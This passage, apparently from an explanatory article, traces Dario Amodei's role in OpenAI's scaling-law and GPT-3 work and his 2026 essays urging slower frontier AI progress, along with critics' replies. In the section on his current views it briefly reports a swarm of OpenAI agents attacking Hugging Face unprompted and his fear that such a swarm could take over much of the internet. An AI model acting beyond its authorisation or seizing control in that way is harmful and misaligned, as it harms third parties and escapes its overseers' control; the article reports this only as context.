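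Secrecy would have had other drawbacks. DeepMind corrected the 2020 rule because it could read the paper and test it, and an outside group then found the mistake in DeepMind's correction. If the work had stayed inside OpenAI, its researchers might have wasted compute for longer. Critics would hardly call this a drawback, since a laboratory that wastes compute makes slower progress, but anyone who relied on the forecast to prepare for new models would have had a worse one.

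A few companies and their investors would also have known more than governments about the likely future of AI. People who might have worked on safety would have had less reason to think the problem was urgent. Jones, for one, changed careers because OpenAI had published its work.

Cottier estimates that keeping both the equations and GPT-3 secret would have gained only about six months. OpenAI would also have had to give up the API. Keeping only the January paper secret would probably have gained less time, but the public would have lost only a technical paper that few people outside AI laboratories were using.

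### What Amodei says now

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, Amodei writes that companies must improve their models more slowly. He came to this view because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

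He proposes that independent evaluators work inside the leading companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this lets others check what Anthropic is doing but doesn't slow the company down, and that every measure that would slow progress depends on somebody else.

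Amodei mentions the danger of a commercial race. But he writes that he and his co-founders have struggled with the balance of risk and benefit "since the beginning of Anthropic", which leaves out the years when they built GPT-3.

He comes closer to the subject in the second essay, from November, where he defends what he calls a race to the top, in which a company succeeds with responsible practices and rivals copy them. He writes that this works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has "made many mistakes" in handling this tension and that its record supports the strategy overall. The admission covers Anthropic's six years as a company. His account of his own career goes from joining the field in 2014 and working on AI's risks in 2016 to the idea behind Anthropic, without mentioning the equations or GPT-3.

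He now argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, which makes that gap more noticeable. If the founders' work at OpenAI brought the field forward by six months, it used up a quarter to a half of the time he now wants. He could reply that six months with today's models are worth far more than six months in 2020, when there was little to study. That is a serious answer, but he doesn't apply it to his own work in these passages.

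### How critics answered

Kampmark (2026), in *Counterfeit righteousness*, asks why the people who warn about superintelligence developed it, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* asks much the same of the whole industry.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the government puts them there, while evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic staff will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

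*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, replies more directly to the race to the top. He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and so encourages its rivals to race and to try to lead on safety too. He considers this a bad trade-off because he finds Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own admission, a company can still set an example from second place. Earlier in the year, thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* had objected to Amodei's claim that others will go ahead regardless. That claim resembles the defence critics attribute to the founders for their actions in 2020, and a company can use it at any date to justify the next model.

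Others think Amodei should go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction but expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

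Even his milder plan has poor political prospects. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind supported the September essay, but Donald Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development. In 2020, Amodei needed only the agreement of OpenAI's leaders to keep GPT-3 off the market, and he couldn't persuade them.
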